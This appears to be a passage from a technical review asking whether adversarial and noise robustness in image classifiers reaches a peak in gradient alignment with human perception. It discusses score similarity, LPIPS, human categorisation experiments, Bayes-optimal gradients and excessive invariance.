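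They also tested networks on datasets the networks hadn't been trained on, because they expected interpretable features to transfer better. For networks trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, accuracy rose from 53.98% for the standard network to about 76% at the two smallest radii and 77.26% at 4/255, then dropped to 69.25% at 8/255. For networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, accuracy peaked at a radius of 0.1 and fell below the standard network's level at 0.3. Transfer accuracy peaked at an intermediate radius in both cases, but a classifier could transfer worse for reasons unrelated to how its gradients look.

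For noise-trained networks, Kaur and colleagues reported no decline even at their highest setting, σ = 1.00, a lot of noise for pixels between 0 and 1. They used ResNet50 networks on ImageNet and followed the gradient for 300 steps, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the starting image. Taking that many steps could hide a modest loss of quality in the gradient itself.

Changing σ also probably changed both the network and the noise over which they averaged its gradient. A check at σ = 0.5 suggests that the averaging matters less than the network, since images made with one noisy copy per step were only slightly less developed than images made with 20. The check doesn't fully separate the two effects, because 300 steps with fresh noise also average over many copies. Replacing the noise-trained networks with networks adversarially trained on their smoothed outputs also made little visible difference.

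The choice of gradient did make a difference, as following the target class's logit gave more convincing images than following the cross-entropy loss.

### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether following a network's gradient changes how people categorise an image, whereas the studies so far were about whether the gradient itself looks right. They trained ResNet50 networks at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10, and included a standard network for comparison. They altered photographs by following each network's gradients, keeping the change within a fixed ℓ2 length. Online participants then saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

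The changes in the first experiment were meant to make the network give any wrong answer. Those from the standard network hardly affected people. Changes of length 30 from the network trained at radius 3 led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. Changes of the same length from the other two robust networks, trained at radii 1 and 10, disrupted people less, so disruption peaked at the middle of the three radii.

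The second experiment changed photographs to look like a chosen category. With changes of length 30, people reported the chosen category about 60% of the time for the networks trained at radii 3 and 10, against roughly 11% by chance. There was therefore no clear fall between the two radii. This task matches perceptual alignment more closely than disrupting a category does, because the change must contain features that people recognise as the target, whereas disruption only requires spoiling the features already there.

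The difference between the two results suggests that the decline at radius 10 isn't a general loss of meaningful content. Shorter gradients can't fully explain it either, because the length of the change had the same limit for all the networks. The gradient's direction must have become less disruptive to people while remaining just as good at producing a chosen category.

Gaziv and colleagues give 95% intervals based on resampling images and participants. These intervals cover uncertainty in the human measurements well, but not variation between networks trained at the same radius. The best radius for disruption could also lie anywhere between 1 and 10, because the study tested only three robust settings.

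Their images were the same size as the skin photographs, so the radii are comparable if the pixel scale was also the same. In that case, the best setting of 3 is at the lower end of the range that Margeloiu and colleagues preferred. A radius of 10 is above the level at which the skin-lesion maps became very noisy, but the network trained at that radius could still produce convincing images of animals. However, the photographs and tasks differ considerably, and following gradients that look noisy at a single image can still produce a recognisable image after many steps.

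*L-WISE* (2024), a later experiment with a similar method, reports that people recognise photographs more accurately as a robust network makes larger changes to them in favour of the correct category. Its ε is the size of the change to the photograph, not the training radius, so its results don't belong on this curve. The steady increase in accuracy doesn't show whether stronger training helps.

A more recent study compares robust networks without varying the radius. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently put in different categories. Sixty participants then chose between the two categories. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with participants only about half the time on the pictures designed to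 target them, which is no better than chance. Other participants' answers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers on the same pictures. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and was not significantly correlated with robust accuracy. The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence against a peak. A rank correlation over 17 classifiers has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relation. The correlation could also be close to zero if agreement rose and then fell with robustness, even if the relation was strong.

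The four main classifiers were all trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and the other 17 came from a ranking for attacks of that size. They differed in architecture, training method and data, so a difference in robust accuracy between two of them isn't the effect of changing a single setting. The experiment also concerns the category that a network chooses, not its gradient. It does show that ranking high for robustness is a poor guide to agreement with people.

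### A peak along a different setting

A recent study found intermediate optima on a whole set of human benchmarks, but it varied something other than robustness. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks with a mixture of two objectives. The discriminative objective rewards a network for predicting the right label, log p(y | x). The generative objective rewards it for assigning high density to real images, log p(x). A weight α sets the balance:

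objective = α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y | x)

Here c rescales the generative term so that both terms have a comparable effect on training. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns nothing from labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues tested 11 values of α with the architecture and data fixed.

Agreement with people peaked at an intermediate α on all six benchmarks. The benchmark closest to perceptual alignment compares maps of which pixels influenced the network with maps of the regions that people clicked on as useful for recognising the object, and agreement there was highest at α = 0.3. The best α was 0.8 for matching how often people disagree about an ambiguous picture, and near 0.5 or 0.6 for most of the other benchmarks.

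This is an analogy to the proposed peak in robustness, not a replication of it. Raising ε, σ or λ makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in its input. Raising α makes it model what images look like, and at α = 1 it also removes the labels. Poor agreement at α = 1 on a test about object categories is therefore almost inevitable, and excessive robustness isn't needed to explain why agreement falls near that value. On one benchmark, which measures preference for an object's shape over its texture, the score kept rising with α, and the optimum is intermediate only when accuracy is also taken into account.

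The result bears on the use of the score as a standard, because the two objectives share the same logits. These networks treat the classifier as an energy-based model, so the generative objective trains the probability-weighted sum of logit gradients to match the score of the data. If the match improved at higher α, the networks beyond 0.3 would have gradients closer to the score but maps that agreed less with people. Chang Ortega and colleagues didn't measure score similarity, and their ImageNet networks worked on compressed images instead of pixels, so this remains a prediction. One extra measurement on their existing networks would test it and show whether the score similarity that Srinivas and colleagues used can rise as human agreement falls.

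## Could the choice of reference score or similarity measure create the peak?

A fixed reference score could create a peak by itself, at least when training noise is varied. Srinivas and colleagues compared all the networks on a dataset with a diffusion score at one noise level, but a classifier trained on noisy images should best match the score at the noise level used in its training. Using logit gradients and LPIPS could also change the shape of the curves. None of these choices can explain the loss of accuracy at high robustness, because accuracy is measured without a diffusion model or a similarity measure.

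### Why the best reference depends on the training noise

Suppose a classifier trains on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Its inputs from class i then have density p_σ(x | i), which is the density of clean images blurred by the noise. Karras and colleagues define the densities behind their diffusion models in the same way. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier outputs the true class probabilities for noisy images:

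p_σ(i | x) = πᵢ p_σ(x | i) / Σⱼ πⱼ p_σ(x | j)

This is Bayes' rule with blurred densities, so the formula for the Bayes gradient still applies, with every score taken at noise level σ:

∇ log p_σ(i | x) = sᵢ(x; σ) − Σⱼ p_σ(j | x) sⱼ(x; σ)

The result is easier to picture in terms of denoised images. Each score is (Dᵢ(x; σ) − x)/σ², where Dᵢ is a denoiser that receives the label i along with the image. An ideal denoiser D without a label returns the average of the Dⱼ, weighted by p_σ(j | x). The image x cancels, leaving

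∇ log p_σ(i | x) = ( Dᵢ(x; σ) − D(x; σ) ) / σ²

The ideal gradient for "cat" is therefore the change in the denoised image when the denoiser receives the label "cat", divided by the noise variance. Since that change depends on the amount of noise, two optimal classifiers trained at different σ can have different gradients.

An invented example with two input directions shows how this could produce a peak. Two equally common Gaussian classes have means that differ by (1, 0.1), and within each class the variances are 1 and 0.01. The ideal gradient under training noise σ is then proportional to

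( 1/(1 + σ²), 0.1/(0.01 + σ²) )

The table gives its cosine with the difference between the two class scores at three reference noise levels.

| Training noise σ | Reference at 0.25 | Reference at 0.5 | Reference at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

All five classifiers are Bayes optimal for the inputs they were trained on, so none is too robust in any useful sense. Yet similarity peaks at σ = 0.25 with the first reference and at σ = 0.5 with the second. With the third, it has no interior peak and is still rising at the end of the range.

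The same could happen in the penalty sweeps, because in a linear model with squared error a gradient penalty acts like input noise. Adversarial training has no σ, so the derivation doesn't cover it, but a fixed reference could still favour an intermediate radius. For Gaussian data with mean μ, the score in a direction with variance a is

−(x − μ) / (a + s²)

where s is the reference noise level. At low s, directions with little variance get much more weight than the others, and in photographs these are mostly fine detail. At high s all directions get nearly equal weight, and the score approaches a negative of the picture with the average image subtracted. If stronger adversarial training gradually removes fine detail from the gradient, the gradient could reach the reference's balance of fine and coarse detail at one radius and move past it at larger ones.

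### How the researchers chose the noise level, and how to test it

Srinivas and colleagues chose noise levels of 0.5 and 1.2 because the estimated scores looked best there. They chose them before running any LPIPS comparison, which is a good safeguard against tuning the reference until a peak appears, but the problem of matching noise levels remains. A score that looks good to a person probably comes from an intermediate noise level, since low levels emphasise fine detail and high levels give little more than a negative of the image. Such a reference would favour networks whose gradients have a similar balance of detail.

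The peak would then reflect a real difference in how the gradients look, since the best match would be with the ones people find clearest. But the decline after the peak wouldn't show that the networks had become more robust than the Bayes optimal classifier.

Checking the idea against the published curves requires converting the noise levels first. Karras and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise levels of 0.5 and 1.2 correspond to 0.25 and 0.6 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They also set the standard deviation of the image data to 0.5 in their models. The noise in the CIFAR-10 reference is therefore as strong as the variation in the images, while the noise in the ImageNet-64x64 reference is 2.4 times as strong as that variation.

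If matching noise levels causes the CIFAR-10 peak, networks trained with noise should do best near σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. But Srinivas and colleagues don't state the pixel scale of their training noise. Many CIFAR-10 training programs also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, about 0.25, which would put the same noise near σ = 1. The paper's public code should show which scale they used.

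The direct test is to recompute the similarity curves at several reference levels, for example 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the diffusion model's scale. This requires new scores for the same images but no new classifiers. If the training noise that gives the highest similarity rises with the reference level, the fixed reference has at least moved the peak. If the most strongly trained networks have lower similarity than the intermediate ones at every reference level, a match between training and reference noise can't explain the fall. Only the positions of the peaks can be compared across reference levels, because changing the reference also changes the maximum possible similarity.

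The test should also cover what input the diffusion model gets. As Srinivas and colleagues write the formula, the denoiser receives the clean image. But at noise level 0.5, the denoiser was trained on images with noise of typical length 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, so a clean image is far from any of its training inputs. The estimated score may therefore be less accurate than the model's good image generation suggests. Adding the same noise to the inputs of both the classifier and the denoiser, then averaging the gradient and the score over many noisy copies, would give both models inputs like those they were trained on.

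### A function added to every logit

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes no prediction, because the factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax. But it shifts each logit gradient by ∇g, and the sum of the gradients over C classes by C∇g. If g(x) = −c‖x − μ‖²/2, where μ is the average image, then ∇g = −c(x − μ), which looks like a photographic negative of the image and resembles the score at high noise levels. A large enough c could therefore give any classifier high score similarity, including one with no robustness.

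*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concluded that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by adding a constant multiple of activations from a pooling layer to all the logits of a convolutional network. This changed the heatmaps based on logits but not those based on probabilities.

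Nobody adds such a function on purpose when training a classifier, so the practical question is what determines it. For the summed gradient on CIFAR-10, part of the answer follows from the structure of the network. Each logit of a ResNet18 is a weighted sum of the same features h(x), plus a constant:

zⱼ = wⱼ · h(x) + bⱼ

Adding one vector to every wⱼ adds the same function to every logit, which doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore has no slope in that direction, and ordinary gradient descent never changes the sum of the wⱼ. Weight decay can shrink the sum but can't turn it. The gradient of the summed logits is

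Σⱼ ∇zⱼ = ∇( (Σⱼ wⱼ) · h(x) )

so it is the gradient of a combination of features whose proportions come from the random starting weights. The features themselves are trained, so the gradient can still look structured. But its sign is arbitrary, because reversing the starting sum would give the same classifier with the opposite summed gradient.

This applies to noise training and adversarial training, with or without momentum. It wouldn't hold exactly for an optimiser that rescales each weight separately, or for a penalty on the logits instead of the probabilities. Where it holds, the cosine between the summed gradient and the unconditional score should average roughly zero over random seeds. A clearly positive average would mean that one of these assumptions fails.

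Srinivas and colleagues chose the sum to match a diffusion model without class labels. Under the energy-based view, the sum should be weighted by probability, but the shift still changes it by ∇g because the weights add up to one.

### What the conditional check settles

Srinivas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the predicted class's logit and a conditional score, and found no qualitative difference from the original curves. This is good evidence that summing the logits didn't create the peak, because a single logit's gradient contains only a tenth of the summed gradient and training determines the rest. Some ambiguity remains, because g still affects a single logit.

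The agreement is weaker evidence that the choice of reference doesn't matter. By the Bayes gradient formula, the conditional score minus the unconditional score equals ∇ log p(i | x), which is usually close to zero when the class is obvious. The two diffusion models should therefore give nearly the same score for most clear photographs, so the check mainly tests the effect of changing the gradient. The agreement also suggests that LPIPS responds to structure that many of a network's gradients share, since a largely random combination of features gave much the same curve as the evidence for a class.

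The small difference between the two scores is also the quantity that the experiment was meant to approximate. Srinivas and colleagues use the score as a proxy because it lies on the same data manifold as the Bayes gradient, and they say they had no better one. Lying on the same manifold is a weak guarantee of similarity, because two random vectors in a 128-dimensional tangent space have a typical cosine of only about 0.09, positive or negative. A closer proxy was available from their own conditional model. For two classes i and k, one can compare

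∇(zᵢ − zₖ) with ( Dᵢ(x; s) − Dₖ(x; s) ) / s²

The shared function g cancels on the left side, and the photograph cancels on the right. The two sides are equal for a classifier that is Bayes optimal at training noise s. But at low s the denoised images may differ only slightly, so errors in the diffusion model could dominate their difference.

Some experiments support using scores as a reference. Ganz and colleagues extracted target gradients from diffusion models and trained classifiers to match them. Srinivas and Fleuret trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with one training term that brings the logit gradients closer to the data's score and another that moves them further away. They followed each network's logit gradients from random starting images and measured how often an independent classifier recognised the intended class in the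 resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Away from the score | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Towards the score | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The network trained away from the score lost only about three points of accuracy, but its gradients became the noisiest of the four. Large differences in how well gradients match the score therefore seem to affect their appearance. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because the gradient-norm penalty produced more recognisable images than training towards the score did. A modest drop in score similarity after a peak might not correspond to a drop in perceptual quality.

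### Logits for alignment, probabilities for sensitivity

The sensitivity curves and the similarity curves are also computed from different outputs. Srinivas and colleagues define the classifier f to return probabilities and measure how much f changes under perturbation, but they take the input gradients before the softmax. Their theorem links a function's off-manifold robustness to that function's own gradient, so it doesn't directly connect the two sets of curves. Adding g to every logit would change the similarity but not the sensitivities.

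With two classes, the gradient of a probability is

∇p₁ = p₁p₂ (∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

The factor p₁p₂ is about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.21 at 70%. A network at 70% confidence can therefore appear about 21 times as sensitive as one at 99% with the same logit gradients. For small perturbations, this factor multiplies the on-manifold and off-manifold responses equally, so it can't make their curves cross, but it can change how steeply both rise or fall along a sweep.

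One reason to prefer logits for the gradient is that they fit the reading of a classifier as a density model, which justifies the comparison with the score. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that loss gradients are close to zero for confident predictions, so noise from training can dominate them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based maps located the relevant region better with logits than with probabilities, and that their performance depended heavily on which was used. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that probabilities are better because their gradients best capture an input's effect on a single class output. The gradient of a logit difference avoids both the shift and the vanishing factor, so it would suit both the alignment and sensitivity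 curves.

### What LPIPS responds to in a gradient

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to measure a property that earlier work had described mostly through pictures, and they chose LPIPS because it matches human perception well. However, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated that match on photographs, and gradients differ from photographs in ways that change with the classifier's robustness.

Srinivas and colleagues don't say how they rescaled the gradients for LPIPS. Without rescaling, a network with very small gradients would produce an almost uniform grey picture, and the similarity would partly depend on gradient length. Dividing by the largest value removes that dependence but makes the result sensitive to extreme pixels. If one pixel has twice the value of any other, it halves the contrast among the rest. Since ℓ∞ adversarial training makes gradients sparser, this effect could grow with the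 training radius. At very large radii, rescaling would also magnify the small remaining gradient of a nearly constant classifier.

LPIPS scales the activations at each position to unit length, so faint noise in an empty background can count as much as a strong edge on the object. If stronger training emptied the gradient's background, the similarity might fall even though the gradient became more specific to the class.

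Image size adds another complication. The usual version of AlexNet reduces a 32-by-32 image to a 7-by-7 grid at the first of the five layers LPIPS uses, a 3-by-3 grid at the second, and a single position at the last three. Those last three layers therefore contain no spatial information about CIFAR-10 gradients unless the gradients are enlarged first. For the 64-by-64 images in ImageNet-64x64, the same layers still have a 3-by-3 grid.

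Colour and smoothness can also affect the score. A standard network's gradient often contains coloured speckle, and removing it could raise the similarity before any recognisable shape appears. Later in the sweep, a gradient could become smoother than the reference and lose similarity again. In a post about comparing adversarial attacks, the institute appliedAI warns that adversarial samples can fool perceptual similarity measures, so a change that people hardly notice may also move the score.

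Cosine similarity avoids several of these problems because it ignores the gradient's length and doesn't require converting the gradient to a picture. It also has a clear chance level, since two random vectors with 3,072 entries have a cosine of about ±0.02. Smooth pictures can agree more by chance, though, because they vary in fewer independent ways. If a gradient consists of the reference plus unrelated noise of equal length, its cosine with the reference is about 0.71.

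But cosine is a poor model of perception. Moving a pattern of fine lines by one pixel hardly changes its appearance but can bring the cosine close to zero or even make it negative. Cosine does reflect the sign of a gradient, which is essential if the gradient is supposed to point towards more probable images. Reversing the sign always turns a cosine of 0.5 into −0.5, whereas LPIPS may change much less because the edges stay in place. Cosine still doesn't solve the problem of a fixed reference, since the peaks in the invented example above are peaks in cosine.

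A few controls would show how much of the LPIPS curve comes from generic texture. The first compares each gradient with the score of a different, randomly chosen image. If the similarity still rises and falls, the curve partly measures how image-like the gradients are in general rather than whether they fit the particular image. The second blurs a weakly robust network's gradients by increasing amounts, which changes their smoothness without changing the classifier. If the similarity rises and falls here too, smoothness alone can produce a peak in LPIPS. Repeating the comparison in greyscale and with the gradients' signs reversed would separate the effects of colour and direction.

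## Does the decline show excessive robustness or a failure of training?

The published curves don't answer this question. Strong training could plausibly have suppressed real signal, but poor optimisation, too little capacity or too little data could have caused some or all of the decline in accuracy and score similarity.

### What the claim requires

Let S(f) be the average change in a classifier's output when an image moves a fixed distance along the manifold, and let f* be the Bayes optimal classifier. The full claim is that S(f) < S(f*) beyond some training strength, and that this lower sensitivity reduces both accuracy and alignment. Srinivas and colleagues observed that S(f), accuracy and score similarity fall. Nobody knows the Bayes optimal classifier for photographs, so the comparison with S(f*) is an inference. The causal link between lower sensitivity and the other two declines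 is also an inference.

Low sensitivity alone wouldn't cause either decline. Suppose one mixes the Bayes optimal classifier's output for C classes half and half with a uniform guess:

f(x) = ½ f*(x) + 1/(2C)

Every change in the output is now half as large, so S(f) = ½ S(f*). But each image keeps the same most probable class, and the gradient of each log probability keeps its direction, so neither accuracy nor alignment falls. Training can cause the declines only if it suppresses some informative directions more than others.

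The Bayes optimal classifier's probabilities may also barely change when a clear photograph is perturbed slightly, because the classifier is so confident. The probabilities of a heavily penalised, less confident network could therefore change more than the Bayes optimal classifier's, even if its logit difference changed far more slowly. A fair comparison would use logit differences, or perturbations large enough to reach other classes.

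### An optimum that drops real signal

Robust training can remove real signal even when the optimisation is perfect. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best robust classifiers for Gaussian classes. For two equally common classes with means +m and −m and unit variance in every feature, a linear classifier with weights w has this accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius ε:

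Φ( (w·m − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The attacker can move every feature by ε towards the wrong class, which costs the classifier ε‖w‖₁. When all entries of m are positive, the best weights are proportional to

wᵢ = max(mᵢ − ε, 0)

In this example, the classes have one strong feature with means ±3 and one weak feature with means ±0.5. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 100 weak features instead of one.

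| ε | Weights | Clean examples misclassified | Cosine with the weights at ε = 0 | Same cosine with 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0.5) | 0.12% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | (2.7, 0.2) | 0.12% | 0.996 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | (2.4, 0) | 0.13% | 0.986 | 0.51 |
| 3.5 | (0, 0) | 50% | undefined | undefined |

The weak feature carries real signal, and it disappears first. With 100 weak features, the cosine drops by about half while the classifier still gets more than 99.8% of clean examples right, so alignment can decline well before accuracy. At ε = 3.5 the gradient vanishes. A classifier that used only the strong feature would still be right on 99.87% of clean examples, but attacks would reduce its accuracy to 31%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time even under attack, so it is the better solution to the robust problem.

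This mechanism depends on the norm. In the same model with ℓ2 attacks, the Bayes optimal classifier is also the most robust one, so the weights keep their direction until ε exceeds the length of m. Srinivas and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks for their adversarially trained networks. A model like this can explain a fall under ℓ2 training only if the variances are unequal, as in the earlier three-direction example.

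Accuracy can also drop abruptly without a failure of optimisation. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes along a line, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data. The Bayes optimal classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts that class has a lower error under attack. More generally, they argue that a region assigned to a class should either have a radius of at least ε or not exist, because an attacker can push every point out of a smaller region. The best classifier can therefore change suddenly when the problem changes slightly. If this happened on CIFAR-10, accuracy would collapse for a few classes before the others.

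### Training that stalls

Adversarial training also becomes harder as ε grows. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that zero weights minimise the adversarial loss of a linear classifier when ε is large enough. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but some of the deep networks trained in the paper also became constant classifiers.

They followed ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 through the first and last 2,000 training updates. At large ε, the loss gradient with respect to the parameters started out small, and the networks stayed near their poor starting point for longer. At the end of training this gradient was larger for larger ε, so the parameters were still moving around instead of settling. Liu and colleagues explain the instability by the way the worst perturbation can jump when the parameters barely move. For smooth losses, the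 parameter gradients at two settings θ₁ and θ₂ can differ by as much as

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where A and B measure how quickly the ordinary gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. The second term remains even when θ₁ and θ₂ are almost the same.

A narrow network can also fail because adversarial training favours units that output zero, since no attack changes their output. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for all training images, the later layers no longer depend on the input and the earlier layers no longer receive a training signal.

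To reduce these problems, Liu and colleagues raised ε gradually from zero during training. The table shows error rates with a constant ε and with a linear increase.

| Network and final ε | Clean error, constant ε | Clean error, gradual ε | Error under attack, constant ε | Error under attack, gradual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST, 0.4 | 1.56% | 1.06% | 8.58% | 6.69% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.25% | 23.56% | 56.22% | 56.09% |
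| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.62% | 18.55% | 55.00% | 53.46% |

The VGG network gained almost five points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, so its training schedule had caused part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from robustness. Clean error hardly changed for ResNet18, the design that Srinivas and colleagues used. This makes an optimisation failure at moderate radii less likely, but a radius of 8/255 may be well below the radii at which robustness becomes excessive.

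The published sweeps have two training problems. Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the penalties grew, and they used three-step attacks on ImageNet-64x64 even at large radii. Their prediction that lower on-manifold sensitivity comes with a higher training loss can't distinguish excessive robustness from a failure of training, because an undertrained network also has a higher training loss.

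Alignment similarly rises and falls under noise training, which doesn't search for a worst perturbation. This is evidence against optimisation failure being the whole explanation. Undertraining also doesn't clearly predict poor alignment, since the standard digit network of Bordt and colleagues lost some of its early tangency during training.

If the decline comes from too little capacity, a wider network should keep its accuracy and alignment up to a larger radius. Liu and colleagues note that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks keeps rising with network size after the clean accuracy of ordinary networks has levelled off. But they also point out that pruning large networks can produce small robust ones. In those cases, the small network could represent a robust solution, but training from scratch at a constant ε failed to find it.

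Training can also start from a network already robust to smaller attacks, as in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020). The loss at the smaller radius stayed low along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. Training this way could show whether the fall in alignment depends on the starting point. If the resulting network had a low robust loss but still had poorly aligned gradients, the training objective would be a more likely cause than the optimisation.

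### A gradient too small to show its direction

A nearly constant classifier has a very short gradient, and rescaling it for display can magnify noise. Suppose the gradient is a meaningful part of length s plus unrelated noise of length n. The cosine between the whole gradient and the meaningful part is typically

s / √(s² + n²)

With n = 0.1, the cosine is 0.995 when s = 1, 0.71 when s = 0.1 and 0.10 when s = 0.01. The meaningful part keeps its direction as s shrinks, but the displayed picture becomes mostly noise.

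This explanation requires the noise to shrink more slowly than the signal. That isn't obviously true, because a uniform penalty should first remove whatever doesn't help classification. But unfinished training could leave some noise behind.

The ten seeds in the CIFAR-10 sweeps allow a check that takes little compute. If the noise is independent between networks, averaging their ten gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √10. A cosine of 0.71 for one network would then rise to about 0.95 for the average. If the networks had all stopped using the same signal, the cosine would rise much less, since averaging can't recover a direction that none of them uses. The best gradients to average would be those of class-logit differences.

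### Perturbations that change the right answer

Robustness is excessive in a more literal sense when a classifier ignores a change that makes the image a different object. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that networks can have this problem without robust training. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute the failure partly to the standard cross-entropy loss. A robust network's invariance is therefore evidence of excessive robust training only if it exceeds an ordinary network's.

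Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that robust training can worsen excessive invariance, in which a classifier ignores changes that alter an input's true class. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which resists every attack but also ignores every real change of class. Even an accurate classifier can have this problem. In their example, a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. A classifier that ignores ten of the dimensions is right on nearly 100% of test points, yet one can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

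The best measurements come from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to image x that changes its correct label. Training at a radius above ε*(x) teaches the network to keep the original label even where it is no longer correct. Because ε* depends on how people see the images, they altered MNIST digits and asked 40 people to label the results.

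An automated method altered digits so that people changed their labels for 21% of them at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and for 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, people changed their labels for 88% at 0.4. The researchers then tested networks on altered digits that people had relabeled. At a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed with them on none. The samples are small, probably a few dozen digits, but the difference is large. Both networks classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

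Tramèr and colleagues also varied the training radius from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed less with people on the altered digits as the radius grew, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. This is good evidence that robust training can suppress sensitivity to real differences, and it rests on human labels, an independent standard that Srinivas and colleagues lacked. But the experiment tested decisions on MNIST, not input gradients on photographs.

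It also differs from the proposed excessive regime, in which accuracy falls steeply. Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can be too robust and still accurate. A dataset may contain features that predict the label and survive large perturbations but don't define the class for people. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST. A network that relies on such features could be fully accurate and still have poorly aligned gradients, so we can't identify the start of excessive robustness from accuracy alone.

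Networks agreed with people more often when trained with small rotations and shifts, which make some of these features less useful. But the networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

Photographs have similar problems. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 32/255 gradually turned images of one class into another. They suggest that networks trained to resist changes of 32/255 may already be too invariant. Better optimisation at such radii could therefore make networks excessively robust.

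In the simplified model in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), attacks on an ordinary classifier change features that don't affect the true class, while attacks on a robust classifier change features that do. As a network's gradients come to resemble real features, its adversarial examples could therefore start to look like other classes, and training on them with the old labels would teach the network to ignore those features. This could reduce alignment and produce a peak at intermediate robustness in adversarial training, but it wouldn't directly explain the peak under noise training, where the perturbations don't follow the gradient.

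*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method improved robustness to class-changing perturbations without reducing robustness to ordinary attacks.

### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes lie far apart, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. If this distance is 2r, a classifier can keep its label constant within r of each image and still label every image correctly.

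| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it (r) | Typical attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106, or 27/255 | 0.031, or 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047, or 12/255 | 0.031, or 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090, or 23/255 | 0.005 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. The typical radius is below r on all four datasets, so overlap between the training images can't explain a loss of accuracy at that radius.

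The proof constructs the classifier explicitly. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest value. No fᵢ can change by more than 1 within distance r, which isn't enough to change the answer. With ℓ2 distances, the gradient of fᵢ points from the nearest image of class i towards x, so it is proportional to the difference between two pictures. Very strong robustness doesn't force a gradient to look like static.

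Such a classifier exists, but it can be hard to learn. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for several robust training methods. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for some of them. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains part of the difficulty. When two classes are exactly 2r apart, many linear classifiers separate them, but only one resists every attack of radius r. Finding it takes enough training examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with the dimension of the data. Test accuracy could therefore fall because there are too few training images, rather than because accuracy and robustness conflict.

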